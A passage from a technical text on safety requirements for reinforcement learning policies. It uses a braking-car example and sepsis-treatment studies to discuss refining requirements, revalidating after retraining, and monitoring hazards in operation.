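Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new description also satisfies the old one. AutoSpec can therefore make a requirement stricter but not relax it, so it cannot correct one that forbids harmless behaviour.

The changes also depend on where the current policy fails, even if another policy would succeed there. If AutoSpec removed the last two states before each of the braking car's crashes, it would forbid Near and Close. Removing the last three would also forbid Far, leaving the car nowhere to drive. Removing starting states needs similar care. If the real system can start in those states, someone has to prevent it, so the change is a restriction on operating conditions.

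Relaxing a requirement remains a human decision. Engineers can justify it by showing that the behaviour they want to permit stays within the accepted risk, for example when they replace a fixed braking distance with one that depends on speed. A policy's failure to meet the requirement does not justify accepting more risk.

### Two requirements for sepsis treatment

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied a policy that recommends one of five levels each of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Vasopressors act within minutes, so doctors change the dose gradually. A sudden drop can make blood pressure fall sharply, and a sudden rise can disturb the heart rhythm. Nothing in the policy's training discouraged sudden changes. It recommended going directly from no vasopressor to the highest dose, or the reverse, for 35% of the 2,160 test patients,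 whereas doctors had done this for 2.6%.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes how two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers developed a requirement. They went through the treatment process and asked what would happen if a dose was missing, unnecessary, late or wrong. A sudden change between two doses was one of the six hazards they identified for vasopressors. They found 19 possible causes, five of them in the design of the learned policy. The resulting requirement was "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice."

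The team changed the policy in two ways. It added the change since the previous dose to the patient's state, so that the policy could take it into account. It also added a penalty to the training objective:

λ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden change fell from 35% to 8%.

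The team considers the requirement met, but 8% is still about three times the doctors' rate. Because the requirement doesn't define "close" numerically, it is unclear whether 8% is good enough. The 0.75 threshold for a sudden change is also too high. Going from no vasopressor to the highest dose is a change of 0.786, which counts as sudden. Going from the lowest nonzero dose to the highest is a change of 0.746, which doesn't count, although the effect on a patient would be almost the same. The recommendations did become smoother overall, but a better requirement would also limit smaller jumps.

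Making the policy safer also lowered its estimated reward. The average reward, estimated from hospital records, was 7.16 for the doctors' treatment, 10.9 for the original policy and 8.07 for the safer one, so the change removed about three quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors. These estimates are uncertain because no patient received the recommended treatment. It is also unclear what the policy would recommend for patients who had received its earlier doses.

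Festor and colleagues addressed hazards in single decisions. Their list includes leaving very low blood pressure untreated, giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, withholding fluids from a patient who probably lacks them, and giving maximum fluids to one who probably has too much. They penalized these decisions in the reward and chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The penalty made the policy recommend them only slightly less often, while the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward subtracts the penalties.

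Both teams changed the policy, which was reasonable because the hazards were real and a less dangerous dose was available. If engineers add a shield to rule out such decisions, doctors need a way to make exceptions. Festor and colleagues note, for example, that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

### What has to be repeated after a change

A new policy invalidates some of the earlier findings but not all of them:

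| Finding | After retraining | After a change in the environment | After a change in the accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk of each state | still valid | recalculate | still valid |
| Sorting into safe, critical and dangerous states | still valid | repeat | repeat |
| Failure probability and criticality | recalculate | recalculate | still valid |
| Proof that the policy meets a limit | repeat | repeat | compare with the new limit |
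| Recorded failures | replay as tests | replay as tests | still valid |

If people change their minds about which states count as unsafe, engineers have to repeat everything.

Even a small correction can change the list of critical states. If retraining fixes only the mistake in Close, the failure probability in Near halves, although the policy acts there as before. Close also moves from the bottom to the top of the ranking by true criticality.

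A retrained policy may also reach states that nobody has examined. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy's actions affect which situations it encounters, and that small errors can add up to a failure even if the policy withstands disturbances at every step. Checking only the corrected states is therefore not enough, and procedures such as RL-STPA repeat the whole analysis after retraining.

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, is designed to preserve safety during retraining. It lists the safe actions in every safety-critical state, then calculates how far each network parameter can move before the policy might choose an action not on the list. After every training step, it moves any parameter outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. In two simple grid worlds, the policy learned new tasks and provably kept its safe behaviour on the old one, while methods that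 only discourage large changes sometimes lost that behaviour.

The guarantee covers only the listed states and actions, so it does not protect against other dangers in the new environment. It also requires a policy that is already safe, and the braking car has no such policy under this definition.

### What to monitor in operation

A simulator can be wrong from the start, or conditions can change later. On a wet road, for example, the braking car might slide from Near into Close 30% of the time instead of 10%. Engineers can detect this without waiting for crashes by counting the slides. Five or more slides in 20 attempts to brake would occur only 4% of the time at the 10% rate, but 76% of the time at the 30% rate. If engineers repeat this test every 20 attempts, they should expect a false alarm about once in 23 tests, so a single alarm is a reason to collect more data.

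The same reasoning applies in a hospital. Jia and colleagues say that teams should reassess the risks while the policy is in use, and suggest testing whether deaths from sepsis change significantly. But changes in mortality take a long time to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 20% requires about 6,000 patients before the change and 6,000 after it. Detecting a rise in sudden dose changes from 3% to 8% requires only about 320 in each period. A monitor should therefore track the hazards in the requirements as well as the final harm.

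Recent evidence supports testing a system where people use it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used sepsis alarm. The model detected only 33% of cases, and 88% of its alarms were false. Another system, TREWS, did better in a study of more than 590,000 hospital visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded to its alarms within three hours than when they did not, although other differences between these patients may explain part of the gap.

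Both systems predict sepsis but do not choose treatments. For fluid treatment, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) finds that most of the evidence still comes from old records. It concludes that decision support is appropriate for now, but that any unsupervised use would first need stronger evidence.

The response should depend on what the monitor detects:

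| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Developers release a new version of the policy | Replay known failures and repeat the analysis before using it |
| An important event is more frequent than the model predicts | Correct the model and recalculate the risks |
| The system meets conditions that the analysis did not cover | Stop or hand over control, then extend the analysis |
| The shield or a human operator steps in more often | Find out whether the policy or the environment has changed |
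| Harm or a near miss occurs in a run that met every requirement | Rewrite the requirements or add one |
| The policy often breaks a requirement without any danger | Check whether the requirement is too wide |

Correcting a model or retraining a policy can take weeks. Narrowing the operating conditions is usually faster, so it is a sensible first response while engineers look for the cause. For example, they could keep the braking car off wet roads until they have measured how often it slides.
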